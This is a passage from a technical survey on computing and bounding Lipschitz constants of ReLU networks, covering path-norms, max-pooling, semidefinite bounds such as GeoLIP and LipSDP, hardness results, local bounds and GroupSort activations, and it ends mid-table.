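Pintore and Després illustrate the problem with A = ((1, 1), (−1, 1)). Its 2-norm is √2, but the 2-norm of |A| is 2. For example, |A| maps the unit vector (1, 1)/√2 to (√2, √2), which has length 2, while A maps it to (√2, 0), which has length √2. A and |A| have the same infinity-norm because that norm depends on only one row at a time, and an input can match the signs of any one row. The 2-norm adds up the squared outputs of all the rows, and no single input matches the signs of both rows of A.

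K3 remains a valid bound in the 2-norm, as Combettes and Pesquet had already proved, but it can exceed the layer product. If both weight matrices equal A, the 2-norm layer product is 2 and K3 is 4. For a square Gaussian matrix with 1,024 rows, replacing the entries with their absolute values multiplies the 2-norm by about 13, and this can happen again at every layer. Semidefinite methods make better use of the slope restriction in the 2-norm.

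### Intervals and paths

K3 is closely related to interval bound propagation, a common verification method that computes a range of possible values for every unit. If input coordinate j of a linear layer can move by at most r_j in either direction, output i can move by at most (|W| r)_i. ReLU never widens a range. Therefore, if every coordinate of the network's input can move by at most ε, the half-width of each output range is at most K3 · ε, where K3 is computed in the infinity-norm.

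We can compute K3 with the same calculation by removing the biases and activations, replacing each weight with its absolute value, and running the network once on an input of all ones. In the example network, the hidden values are 4 and 2, and the output is 4 + 3 · 2 = 10.

At (0, 1.2), interval propagation certifies a radius of 0.3, exactly margin / K3, because both units stay on throughout the corresponding square. At other inputs it can give a tighter bound than K3. Around (−2, 0) with ε = 0.5, the first unit stays off and the output ranges from 3 to 9, a half-width of 6ε rather than 10ε. The Fast-Lip method in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) similarly bounds each gradient entry from below and above, layer by layer, over the activation patterns possible near a given input. These limits give a bound on the local Lipschitz constant.

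K3 is also called a path-norm because it sums absolute weight products over paths. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) shows that K3 bounds L_∞ for any ReLU network whose connections form no loops, not just those arranged in simple layers. It also shows that K3 never exceeds a suitably extended layer product.

Path-norms have another advantage over layer norms. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c changes neither the network's function nor any path product, so K3 stays the same. K4 also stays the same, but the layer product changes. In the example network, applying c = 2 to the second hidden unit lowers the infinity-norm product from 16 to 10, which equals K3, while c = 100 raises it to 206.

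*A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2025) uses the same invariance to rescaling to bound how much the output changes when the weights change, which matters for pruning and for storing weights at lower precision. Because of this invariance, a large layer norm may reflect only how the weights are scaled.

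### Tests on random networks and on polynomials

Pintore and Després first tested the bounds on 1,000 random networks with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 units, and 3 outputs. These networks are small enough that K can be computed by checking every pattern. In the infinity-norm, K averaged 14 per cent of the layer product. K4 averaged 29 per cent, K1 45 per cent and K3 55 per cent, so K4 was typically about twice K.

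The comparison also included K2, a bound by Virmaux and Scaman that factorizes each weight matrix and checks the activation patterns of one layer at a time. It averaged 33 per cent. The computation it requires grows exponentially with the width of a layer, so it can't be computed exactly for ordinary networks.

Combettes and Pesquet had run the same experiment in the 2-norm, where K averaged 45 per cent of the layer product and K1 averaged 67 per cent. The layer product is thus much looser in the infinity-norm, where it overestimates K by a factor of about seven, compared with about two in the 2-norm. A better bound can therefore improve on it more in the infinity-norm.

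These networks are tiny, however, and absolute-value bounds are much less useful for wide random networks. When a matrix has many independent entries, its absolute row sums are all similar, so K3 is only slightly smaller than the layer product. K4 is at least K3/2^k, because K3 is one of the terms it averages. For the random networks of width 1,024 in the previous section, each extra layer therefore multiplies K4 by at least about 18 in the long run, while the true L_∞ barely changes.

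The second test used networks that approximate x² on the interval from 0 to 1. They are built from the hat function g, which rises from 0 to 1 with slope 2 and then falls back to 0 with slope −2. Writing g_r for g applied r times,

x² = x − Σ_{r≥1} g_r(x)/4^r.

Stopping after ℓ terms gives a function whose exact Lipschitz constant is 2 − 2^(−ℓ). Pintore and Després represented each hat as 1 − ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2x). With this representation, K4 equalled the exact constant at every depth they listed.

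| ℓ | Exact | K4 | K3 | K2 | K1 | Layer product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.875 | 4 | 6.46 | 6.92 | 33 |
| 6 | 1.984 | 1.984 | 7 | 49.2 | 66.0 | 2,049 |

The weights of a single hat explain the last two rows of K3 and K4. The incoming weights are 2 and −2, and both outgoing weights are −1. Without the ReLUs the two paths cancel, so the first term of K4 is zero and K4 = ½ (0 + 4) = 2, which is the true slope. K3 is 4. After r hats, K4 is 2^r and K3 is 4^r. The formula divides both by 4^r, so the K4 terms are 2^−r and have a finite sum, while every K3 term is 1.

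The result depends on how the function is written. The hat can also be written as ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2), which gives K4 = ½ (2 + 6) = 4, twice the true slope. The value 4 would require the second unit to be on while the first is off, which no input can cause. Although the function is the same, K4 now grows linearly with depth and all the other bounds grow exponentially.

In the third test, the network approximated the product xy on the square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate. One version had layers alternating between 33 and 15 units, and the other between 42 and 15. Every bound that Pintore and Després could compute grew exponentially with depth. K4 was again the smallest, but unlike for x², it was not exact. The wider version's bounds were smaller and grew more slowly, which Pintore and Després attribute to its more symmetric construction.

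### The norm of a convolution

A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image. It is a linear map, so it has a weight matrix, but that matrix is usually far too large to write out. In *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, Liang and Huang (2021) derive the matrix's 1-norm and infinity-norm directly from the filters. Let K_{ijab} be the weight from input channel j to output channel i at position (a, b) in the filter.

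A row of the matrix lists the weights that produce one output pixel. Away from the image border this is one complete filter, so

‖conv‖∞ = max over i of Σ_{j,a,b} |K_{ijab}|.

A column lists the weights through which one input pixel affects the output. If the filter moves one pixel at a time, every filter position eventually covers that pixel, and

‖conv‖₁ = max over j of Σ_{i,a,b} |K_{ijab}|.

When the filter moves s pixels at a time (stride s > 1), each input pixel is multiplied only by filter entries whose row numbers differ by multiples of s and whose column numbers do too. The sum for the 1-norm runs over one such group, and the norm is the largest sum over all groups and input channels. For example, a single 3 by 3 filter of ones has infinity-norm 9 for any stride. Its 1-norm is 9 at stride 1 but 4 at stride 2, where the largest group consists of the four corners. The formulas assume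 zero padding and an image large enough for the filter to fit without touching the padding.

The spectral norm has no such formula. Power iteration computes it by repeatedly applying the convolution and its transpose. Another method computes singular values from the convolution's circulant structure but works only at stride 1. For a 5 by 5 convolution from 512 to 256 channels, Liang and Huang needed 255 seconds for 100 power-iteration computations on a graphics card. Their infinity-norm formula took 0.018 seconds, about 14,000 times less. This difference matters for training methods that compute these norms at every step.

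### Max-pooling

A max-pooling layer replaces each small window of an image by its largest value. Pintore and Després split it as they split ReLU:

max(x₁, x₂) = ½ (x₁ + x₂) + ½ |x₁ − x₂|.

The gradient of the maximum is (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the maximum has Lipschitz constant 1 in every p-norm. The gradients of the sum and the difference are (1, 1) and (1, −1) up to sign. Each has q-norm 2^(1/q), where q is the dual exponent of p, so the triangle inequality gives only 2^(1/q) as a bound for the maximum. This bound is 1 in the 1-norm (where q is infinite), √2 in the 2-norm, and 2 in the infinity-norm.

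The difference comes from which input changes each norm allows. Under the infinity-norm, a change of size 1 can raise both x₁ and x₂ by 1, which raises their sum by 2, or move them in opposite directions, which changes their difference by 2. No single change does both, but the triangle inequality adds the two worst cases. Under the 1-norm, changing x₁ alone by 1 is the worst case for both the sum and the difference. In other norms, the loss compounds when the split is repeated. Taking the maximum of four numbers one at a time gives a factor of 2^(3/q), which is 8 in the infinity-norm.

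To avoid the repetition, Pintore and Després also split the maximum of a whole window at once. They call this the implicit approach and call the repeated pairwise split the explicit approach. They compared the two on three convolutional networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Model A had one average-pooling layer and one max-pooling layer. Model B had two max-pooling layers, and model C was model B with twice as many filters and hidden units. All three classified 97 to 98 per cent of the test images correctly.

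The implicit bounds were far smaller. But the comparison may be a poor test of the explicit approach itself, because the two infinity-norm layer products should be equal for 2 by 2 windows. In the published results, they differ by a factor of 2,500 for model B and 40,000 for model C. These factors are the squares of 5 · 10 and 10 · 20, the products of the numbers of filters in each model's two convolutional layers. Max-pooling treats each channel separately, so the number of filters should not affect its norm. This suggests that the explicit computation added up channels by mistake.

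The table below shows the implicit bounds for the networks trained without regularization. The last column is the layer product computed with the true Lipschitz constant of 1 for each max-pooling layer, instead of the 4 that the split gives for a 2 by 2 window.

| Model | Layer product, 1-norm | K4, 1-norm | Layer product, infinity-norm | K4, infinity-norm | Corrected product, infinity-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
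| A | 2,172 | 235 | 76,020 | 8,197 | 19,005 |
| B | 8,916 | 995 | 392,500 | 33,280 | 24,531 |
| C | 13,480 | 1,216 | 638,800 | 38,320 | 39,925 |

In the 1-norm, K4 is about a tenth of the layer product. The reduction seems similar in the infinity-norm, but much of it only makes up for how much the max-pooling split loosened the layer product. The corrected layer product is smaller than K4 for model B and nearly equal to it for model C. With weight regularization, it was smaller than K4 for both models. The corrected product takes almost no computation, so one can use the smaller of the two values.

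None of these values gives a useful infinity-norm certificate. Using K4 to guarantee model A's prediction against a change of one grey level (1/255) in every pixel would require a margin of 64. The strongest regularization reduced K4 to 642 and the required margin to about 5, with an accuracy of 95 to 97 per cent.

### Large layer norms in robust networks

Liang and Huang tested whether penalizing layer norms during training makes networks more robust, using four convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10. They compared ordinary weight decay, a method that clips singular values, and their own norm decay, which adds the average 1-norm or infinity-norm of the layers to the training loss. They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks.

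None of the penalties noticeably protected against infinity-norm changes of 4/255 or 8/255. At 1/255 the results were mixed. An unregularized ResNet-18 classified 37.0 per cent of the attacked images correctly. The strongest infinity-norm decay reduced this to 20.0 per cent, while clipping singular values at 1.5 raised it to 43.2 per cent. The strongest penalties usually did the most harm, although regularization often improved accuracy on unaltered images.

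Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, produced far more robust networks, but their layer norms were similar to or larger than those of normally trained networks. Liang and Huang conclude that small layer norms may be neither necessary nor effective for robustness, and support this with two theoretical results.

A network's layer norms can all be arbitrarily large while its Lipschitz constant is zero. For example, f(x) = c · ReLU(−c · ReLU(cx)) with c > 0 is zero for every x, but the product of its layer norms is c³. The bounds K1, K3 and K4 are no smaller, because they all allow for an activation pattern in which both units are on.

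The second result is that if inputs from different classes are always more than 2ε apart, a network can classify every input correctly under any change of size up to ε and still have an arbitrarily large global Lipschitz constant. This is possible because the network can be very steep at points more than ε from every real input.

These results show that networks with large norms are not necessarily vulnerable to attack, but the certificates remain valid. The penalties in the experiments reduced norms without controlling the margin, so they may not have enlarged any certified radius. AutoAttack also measures something different from a certificate, since a network can withstand every known attack even when its best available bound guarantees almost no robustness.

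One of Liang and Huang's comparisons also mixes norms. They cite a published network with orthogonal convolutions that kept only 8.4 per cent accuracy under infinity-norm attacks of 8/255, while the best methods of the time kept 59.5 per cent. Orthogonal layers limit the Lipschitz constant in the 2-norm, which guarantees little against infinity-norm changes to images of this size. The low score is therefore weak evidence against Lipschitz constraints that match the norm of the attack.

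## Semidefinite bounds for infinity-norm perturbations

The previous section's method for computing K, the largest gradient norm over all activation patterns, checks every pattern, so it is practical only for tiny networks. For a network with one hidden layer, semidefinite programming (convex optimization in which the unknown is a matrix) gives an upper bound on K in polynomial time. In the infinity-norm, this bound is at most 1.783 times K. The guarantee comes from work on a matrix norm that uses the infinity-norm for the input and the 1-norm for the output.

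### Matrix norms that are hard to compute

The induced 1-norm, 2-norm and infinity-norm are easier to compute than other induced p-norms. Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2009), in *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞*, prove that unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the norm for any other rational p to relative error ε in time polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the matrix. This holds even if every entry is −1, 0 or 1. For p above 2, *Approximating Matrix p-norms* (2010) shows that even estimating the norm within any fixed constant factor is NP-hard. Transposing a matrix swaps p for its dual exponent, so this result also holds for p between 1 and 2.

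Mixed norms are easy to compute if the input norm is the 1-norm or the output norm is the infinity-norm, because the maximum then comes from a single column or a single row. The ∞→1 norm fits neither case. Computing it means maximizing a sum over all the rows across the 2^n corners of a cube, and different rows may reach their largest absolute values at different corners.

Hendrickx and Olshevsky's proof for the ∞→p norms shows why these norms are hard to compute. A graph can be represented by a matrix with one row per edge, with 1 in the column of one endpoint, −1 in the column of the other and zeros elsewhere. If x assigns 1 or −1 to each vertex, the product of a row with x is ±2 when the edge joins vertices of opposite sign, and 0 otherwise. The ∞→1 norm is therefore twice the largest number of edges that can run between two groups of vertices. In a triangle, at most two of the three edges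 can join opposite signs, so the norm is 4. Finding this largest number of edges for a general graph is the Max-Cut problem, which is NP-hard even to approximate closely.

The ∞→1 norm is easy to compute if the matrix has no negative entries, because the best input is then all ones and the norm is the sum of the entries. For positive semidefinite matrices, the norm is still NP-hard to approximate to a sufficiently small fixed error, according to *Approximating q → p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* (2025).

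### From activation patterns to signs

Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, turn the search over activation patterns into an ∞→1 problem and call their tool GeoLIP. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, let A be the matrix whose i-th column is the i-th row of W1 multiplied by the i-th output weight. If y has a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off, the gradient is Ay. For the infinity-norm, K is the largest value of ‖Ay‖₁ over all y.

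The 1-norm of a vector is its largest dot product with a vector of signs s, so K is the maximum of s · Ay over s and y. The entries of y are 0 or 1, but substituting y = (t + e)/2, where e is the all-ones vector, turns them into signs t:

K = ½ max s · (At + Ae).

One more sign τ, multiplying Ae, puts this in the standard form. Allowing τ = −1 does not raise the maximum, because flipping s, t and τ together leaves the value unchanged. Therefore

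K = ½ ‖(A, Ae)‖ with the ∞→1 norm,

where (A, Ae) is A with Ae added as an extra column. In the example network, A = ((2, −3), (2, 3)) and the extended matrix is ((2, −3, −1), (2, 3, 5)). Setting all three signs to 1 gives (−2, 10), whose 1-norm is 12, so K = 6.

The absolute values of the extended matrix's entries sum to 16, and half of that is 8, the value of K4 in the previous section. For one hidden layer, K4 is therefore the same ∞→1 problem with the signs removed. GeoLIP keeps the signs, but Wang and colleagues prove that computing K exactly with the signs kept is NP-hard.

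K is much easier to find for the 1-norm, where it is the largest absolute entry of any Ay. For each row of A, we add up the positive entries and the negative entries separately and keep the larger total in absolute value. The second row of the example gives 2 + 3 = 5, which is the exact L_1.

### Replacing signs with vectors

The semidefinite relaxation replaces each sign by a unit vector and each product of two signs by a dot product. A sign is a unit vector in one dimension, so every original choice is still allowed and the maximum cannot decrease. The variable is now the matrix X of all the dot products, which must be positive semidefinite with ones on its diagonal. The objective is linear in X.

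For the triangle, relaxing signs to unit vectors raises the maximum from 4 to 3√3 ≈ 5.20. Two of any three signs must be equal, but three unit vectors in a plane can point 120 degrees apart, which puts each pair at distance √3.

For the example network, the two signs in s become unit vectors with dot product c. The best vectors for the other three signs can then be written down directly, which leaves

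½ (2√(2 + 2c) + 3√(2 − 2c) + √(26 − 10c)).

With ordinary signs, c can only be 1 or −1, which give 4 and 6 respectively. The maximum is 6.41, at c ≈ −0.68, about 7 per cent above K. At the input (0, 1.2), this bound certifies an infinity-norm radius of 0.47, compared with 0.375 from K4 and the exact radius of 0.5.

Grothendieck's inequality, which Alexander Grothendieck proved in 1956, limits how much the relaxation can overestimate the ∞→1 norm. For a matrix of any size, the relaxed maximum is at most K_G times the norm. The exact value of the constant K_G is unknown, but it is below 1.783. A GeoLIP bound for one hidden layer therefore lies between K and 1.783 K, however wide the layer is.

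One proof converts the vectors back into signs by drawing a random hyperplane through the origin and giving each vector the sign 1 or −1 according to its side. The average product of two such signs is 2/π times the arcsine of the vectors' dot product. The arcsine is not linear, but Jean-Louis Krivine showed in 1979 how to change the vectors beforehand so that the arcsine cancels out. The signs then reach, on average, 56.1 per cent of the relaxed maximum. Some choice of signs must do at least as well as the average, so the relaxed maximum is at most 1/0.561 ≈ 1.78 times the true one.

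A better polynomial-time guarantee is unlikely. Wang and colleagues cite a result by Raghavendra and Steurer that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the ∞→1 norm to within a constant factor smaller than K_G if P ≠ NP and the unique games conjecture (a widely used assumption in complexity theory) is true.

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had already published essentially the same program in 2018, as a heuristic without this guarantee. They also used it in training, adjusting the network's weights and the certificate's variables together. On the MNIST digits, they trained a two-layer network and proved that changing each pixel by up to 0.1 could not raise its test error above 35 per cent. In the same year, Wong and Kolter lowered that bound to under 6 per cent with a convolutional network. Their method bounds the outputs near each image instead of using one global constant, and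 it works for deeper networks.

### The 2-norm and LipSDP

For the 2-norm, K is the largest value of ‖Ay‖₂, so K² is the maximum of a quadratic form with a positive semidefinite matrix. The same kind of relaxation has a better guarantee for such forms, and the resulting bound on L_2 is at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.253 times K. In the example network the bound is exact and equals √26 ≈ 5.10.

The guarantee depends on the norm because computing K for the p-norm is an ∞→q problem, where q is the dual exponent. *Inapproximability of Matrix p → q Norms* (Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and Guruswami, 2018) reports that constant-factor approximations exist for such problems if q is at most 2, which means p is at least 2. For q above 2, it reports that the problem is hard to approximate even within almost polynomial factors. The 1-norm, where q is infinite, is an exception, as the row-by-row calculation above shows, so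 the hard cases have p strictly between 1 and 2.

LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, reaches the 2-norm bound by another route. It follows an input change δ through the network without referring to activation patterns. Suppose the input of hidden unit i changes by z_i and its output by r_i. ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1, so r_i lies between 0 and z_i, and r_i (z_i − r_i) ≥ 0. LipSDP looks for nonnegative weights λ_i and the smallest ζ such that

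(W2 r)² + Σ λ_i r_i (z_i − r_i) ≤ ζ ‖δ‖₂²

for every δ and every r, including values of r that no input change could produce. For real changes, the terms in the sum are nonnegative, so the output changes by at most √ζ ‖δ‖₂. The condition is equivalent to a certain matrix being positive semidefinite, which makes this a semidefinite program too. In the example network, λ = (6.5, 26) works with ζ = 26 and gives the exact constant.

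Wang and colleagues prove that, for networks with one hidden layer, LipSDP is the dual of their 2-norm program and has the same optimal value. The dual form is useful because any weights that satisfy its condition give a valid bound, even if they are not optimal.

For the infinity-norm, a separate multiplier τ_j for each input coordinate replaces the single multiplier ζ. The right-hand side becomes Σ τ_j δ_j², which is at most Σ τ_j when no coordinate changes by more than 1, so L_∞ is at most √(Σ τ_j). Setting every τ_j to LipSDP's ζ gives the same result as converting the LipSDP bound from the 2-norm, so the infinity-norm program can never do worse than the converted bound. In the example, the converted bound is 7.21, while the best multipliers, about 13.8 and 27.3, again give 6.41.

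The original LipSDP paper included a more precise variant, LipSDP-Network, with additional terms that link different units. Pauli and colleagues later showed that its result can fail to be an upper bound. LipSDP-Neuron, which uses one weight per unit, is sound. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) therefore uses only one weight per unit.

### Deeper networks

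With two or more hidden layers, the gradient contains products of on–off variables from different layers. K is then the maximum of a polynomial whose degree grows with depth, and no longer an ∞→1 norm. Wang and colleagues leave open whether their bound has a constant-factor guarantee in this case.

The dual form still extends to deep networks. Each unit in each layer satisfies r_i (z_i − r_i) ≥ 0, where z_i depends on the changes in the previous layer. Adding these terms with nonnegative weights gives one larger semidefinite program. The part of its matrix that describes the network is the same as in LipSDP. Wang and colleagues note that skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next layers, can be included in the same way.

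The matrix has a row for every input and every hidden unit, which limits the size of network the method can handle. Several papers from 2022 to 2024 reduce the computation LipSDP requires by breaking the program into smaller parts, for example by using the fact that only neighbouring layers interact. The infinity-norm program has the same layered structure, so some of these techniques may carry over.

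### Measured bounds and running times

Wang and colleagues tested GeoLIP on fully connected networks they had trained on MNIST without a robustness penalty. Each bound is on L_∞ for the score of one class, the digit 8. They compared GeoLIP with the layer product and with LiPopt, a method by Latorre, Rolland and Cevher that maximizes the gradient polynomial through a series of linear programs. They also computed the gradient at 200,000 random inputs and used the largest gradient norm as a lower bound on L_∞. For the two smallest networks, they found K by checking every pattern.

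| Hidden units | Largest sampled gradient | K | GeoLIP | LiPopt | Layer product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 134.8 | 134.8 | 142.2 | 180.4 | 411.9 |
| 16 | 175.2 | 175.2 | 185.2 | 259.4 | 578.5 |
| 64 | 253.9 | – | 287.6 | 510.0 | 1,208 |
| 256 | 307.0 | – | 425.0 | 1,012 | 2,697 |
| 2 layers of 64 | 311.9 | – | 529.4 | – | 9,024 |
| 6 layers of 64 | 1,169 | – | 5,157 | – | 14.2 million |
| 7 layers of 64 | 1,131 | – | 8,327 | – | 82.4 million |

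For 8 and 16 units, the largest sampled gradient equals K to the precision given. L_∞ lies between the two, so it also equals K to that precision, and GeoLIP overestimates it by only about 6 per cent. For 256 units, L_∞ lies between 307 and 425.

The range is much wider for the deepest network, from 1,131 to 8,327, although GeoLIP's bound is about 10,000 times smaller than the layer product. The gap could arise because random inputs miss the steepest regions, K exceeds L_∞, or the relaxation is loose. The experiment cannot distinguish between these causes.

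For 256 hidden units, the vector form of GeoLIP took 71 seconds per class, the dual form 976 seconds and LiPopt 2,690 seconds. The dual form took 330 seconds for the network with seven hidden layers. The programs used different solvers, so these times are only roughly comparable. LiPopt's main limitation is depth, because the degree of its linear programs must be at least the number of weight matrices. Even for 8 hidden units, its projected running time at degree 3 was more than 200 hours, so Wang and colleagues could use it only with one hidden layer.

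They argue that converting a 2-norm bound into an infinity-norm bound is too loose to be useful in practice, but their own results suggest that the loss is modest. Their semidefinite 2-norm bound for 256 hidden units is 18.6. With 784 inputs, conversion multiplies it by 28, which gives 521. GeoLIP's direct infinity-norm bound is 425, only 18 per cent smaller, and the reduction is between 18 and 25 per cent across all five widths they tested. From 16 hidden units upwards, the converted bound is also tighter than LiPopt's. These comparisons assume that the 2-norm and infinity-norm experiments used the same trained networks, which seems likely.

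The bounds are still large for certification. With a constant of 425, changing every pixel by one grey level (1/255) could move the score by up to 1.7. For the network with seven hidden layers, the same change could move the score by up to 33.

### Reachable and unreachable patterns

GeoLIP's guarantee is compatible with the hardness theorem of Jordan and Dimakis. Under the exponential time hypothesis, that theorem rules out any polynomial-time approximation of the true Lipschitz constant L_∞ within a constant factor, but GeoLIP approximates K, which also counts patterns that no input can produce.

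K can be much larger than L_∞ even in a simple network. For example, a network may have one input and an even number n of hidden units that switch on at x = 1, 2, …, n, with output weights alternating between 1 and −1. As x grows, the slope alternates between 1 and 0, so L_∞ = 1. K also allows every unit with a positive weight to be on while the others are off, which gives n/2. GeoLIP's bound is at least n/2, so it is far above the true maximum slope when n is large.

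Jordan and Dimakis build their hard networks from graphs. Each vertex has one input, and the first hidden layer limits each input's effect to the range from −1 to 1. The second hidden layer has one unit per vertex, which switches on only if that vertex's input is close to 1 and the inputs of all its neighbours are close to −1, so the units of two neighbouring vertices can never be on together. With suitable output weights, L_∞ equals the size of the largest set of vertices with no edges between them, which is extremely hard to approximate. If all n vertices are joined to one another, L_∞ is 1, but K is at least n − 2 because it allows all n units to be on at once.

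This construction needs two hidden layers. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that computing L_p exactly is NP-hard for every p, even with one hidden layer. The contrast is clearest in the 1-norm, where K requires only sums over the rows of A, but finding L_1 is NP-hard because it is hard to determine which patterns can occur.

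K = L_∞ if the network has one hidden layer and no negative output weights. For a fixed choice of signs s, the best pattern turns on exactly the units whose weights have a positive dot product with s. The input s produces this pattern, or a large multiple of s does if there are biases. GeoLIP's guarantee therefore applies to the true constant in these networks.

If such a network also has no biases, L_∞ is the largest value of f at the corners of the cube, and L_1 is the largest value at the corners of the diamond. The example network is of this kind, so its L_∞ is f(−1, 1) = 6 and its L_1 is f(0, 1) = 5. With d inputs, the diamond has 2d corners, while the cube has 2^d. Froese and colleagues prove a similar contrast for a broader class of networks whose output is a convex function of the input. For these networks, computing L_1 takes polynomial time, while the algorithm that Froese and colleagues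 give for L_∞ may take time exponential in the number of inputs.

### Exact and local bounds

A certificate for one input requires a Lipschitz constant only for the region around that input. At (2, 0), the example network has f = 4 and a margin of 1. In the square of radius 1 around this point, only the first unit is on, so the local L_∞ is 4. This certifies a radius of 0.25, which is exact, whereas the global constant of 6 certifies only 0.17. The local constant must hold at least out to the radius it certifies, as it does here.

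LipMIP, the exact method by Jordan and Dimakis, is designed for such regions. It represents the network and its gradient in a mixed-integer program, so it excludes unreachable patterns. They used it to measure the error of faster methods within infinity-norm balls of radius 0.1. The networks had three hidden layers of 20 units and distinguished the digits 1 and 7. LipMIP took 69 seconds on average. A linear relaxation of the same program took a quarter of a second and overestimated the local constant by 39 per cent. Fast-Lip took 0.002 seconds and overestimated it by 63 per cent. LipSDP overestimated it by 114 per cent, partly because it gives a global bound in the 2-norm.

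The ranking of the methods changed for small networks with ten inputs when the region was the whole unit cube. LipSDP's error was 39 per cent, while the linear relaxation overestimated the constant by 362 per cent and Fast-Lip by 388 per cent. The local methods lose their advantage in a large region because simple bounds can identify few units that stay on or off, compared with many in a small region.

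Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, extend local infinity-norm bounds to larger networks. Their method first bounds the input of every unit over the region, which shows which units are certainly on, certainly off or uncertain. It then works backwards through the chain rule. At an uncertain unit, the gradient g arriving from the later layers is multiplied by an unknown slope between 0 and 1. If g lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the product is at most max(0, g), and the straight line

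u (g − l)/(u − l)

lies above max(0, g) throughout that range. The line still depends on g, so positive and negative contributions can cancel when the calculation reaches earlier layers. RecurJac, an improved version of Fast-Lip, keeps only the fixed limits of the product in such cases and loses this cancellation.

If the bound is still too loose, the method can split an uncertain unit into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off, and keep the larger of the two bounds. Each split takes more time but can tighten the result. Shi and colleagues report bounds comparable to exact values on very small networks, and also applied the method to convolutional networks too large for LipMIP.

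*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) describes semidefinite programming as a leading efficient approach to Lipschitz verification and lists newer exact algorithms based on quadratic programs and on case splitting. A network can instead be trained so that its layer product is already tight, which avoids solving a large optimization problem afterwards.

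## Sorting networks with infinity-norm weights, and a one-norm classifier in particle physics

One way to train a network with a tight layer product is to keep every layer's norm at 1 or below and then multiply the output by the Lipschitz constant the application allows. With ReLU activations, this rules out some simple functions, such as the absolute value |x|, even though |x| has Lipschitz constant 1.

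### Why ReLU networks fail on |x|

The usual ReLU formula for the absolute value is |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its first weight matrix is the column (1, −1) and its second is the row (1, 1). The layer product is 2 in all three norms: 1 · 2 in the infinity-norm, √2 · √2 in the 2-norm and 2 · 1 in the 1-norm. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, prove that no ReLU network that computes |x| has a smaller layer product in the infinity-norm, whatever its width or depth.

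Their proof follows the slope of each unit along a straight line through the input space. They add up how much the slope rises and falls along the line, plus the absolute slopes at the two far ends, and call the total the unit's intrinsic variability. It is 2 for a function with constant slope 1, and 4 for |x|, because the slope changes by 2 and has absolute value 1 at each end.

ReLU cannot increase this total. For example, ReLU(x) has one slope change of 1 and end slopes of 0 and 1, so its total is 2, the same as for x. The total of a weighted sum of units is at most the sum of their totals, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Each layer therefore multiplies the largest total by at most its largest absolute row sum, which is its infinity-norm. If the product of the layers' infinity-norms is k, the network's total is at most 2k, so |x| requires k ≥ 2.

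Functions with more corners need larger layer products. A zigzag with n corners and slopes alternating between 1 and −1 has Lipschitz constant 1, but its intrinsic variability is 2n + 2, so its layer product is at least n + 1. The slope of sin(x) rises and falls forever, so no finite layer product is enough to approximate sin(x) closely along the whole line.

Huster and colleagues extend their limit to the 2-norm by claiming that a matrix's 2-norm never exceeds its infinity-norm. This is false, because the column (1, 1) has 2-norm √2 and infinity-norm 1. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) give a valid argument for the 2-norm in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*. It covers every activation that acts on each unit separately, never decreases and has slope at most 1. They prove that a network with such activations is linear if all its weight matrices have 2-norm at most 1 and its gradient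 has 2-norm 1 almost everywhere.

The gradient cannot grow as it passes backwards through such a network, so its length must be 1 at every layer. Let w_i be the output weights and s_i the slopes of the last hidden units. Then Σ w_i² s_i² and Σ w_i² must both equal 1, so s_i = 1 for every unit with nonzero w_i. These units therefore act linearly, and the last two weight matrices merge into one. Repeating the argument removes every hidden layer.

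The obstacle is the layer product, not the Lipschitz constant itself. For the two-unit ReLU network above, the bound K over all activation patterns is exactly 1. Huster and colleagues also show that a global constant could in principle certify large radii. If points of different classes are always more than c apart, some function with constant 2/c classifies them all correctly with radius c/2. For 95 per cent of images, the infinity-norm distance to the nearest image of another class is at least 0.98 on MNIST and 0.39 on CIFAR-10, which would allow radii of 0.49 and 0.20. But the function in their proof looks up the nearest known example, and they expect it to generalize poorly. The ReLU networks they trained with a penalty on the layer product stayed far below these radii, even on the training images.

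Zhang and colleagues later found a stronger limit on elementwise activations in the infinity-norm, using Boolean functions, which the next section covers.

### Sorting preserves every p-norm

GroupSort, which Anil and colleagues introduced, divides the units of a layer into groups and sorts the values within each group. MaxMin is GroupSort with groups of two, so it turns (a, b) into (max(a, b), min(a, b)). Chernodub and Nowicki had proposed the same pairwise operation in 2016 under another name.

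As long as a small change does not alter the order within a group, sorting only rearranges the entries of the change, so the Jacobian is a permutation matrix. Sorting therefore preserves the change's p-norm for every p, because a p-norm does not depend on the order of a vector's entries. When two values cross, the Jacobian switches to another permutation matrix, and the Lipschitz constant remains 1. ReLU, by contrast, sets the change to zero in every unit that is off. Sorting can still reproduce ReLU, since MaxMin(t, 0) = (ReLU(t), −ReLU(−t)).

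MaxMin can compute |x| with every layer at norm exactly 1, in whichever of the three norms is chosen:

| Norm of each layer | First weights | After MaxMin | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|
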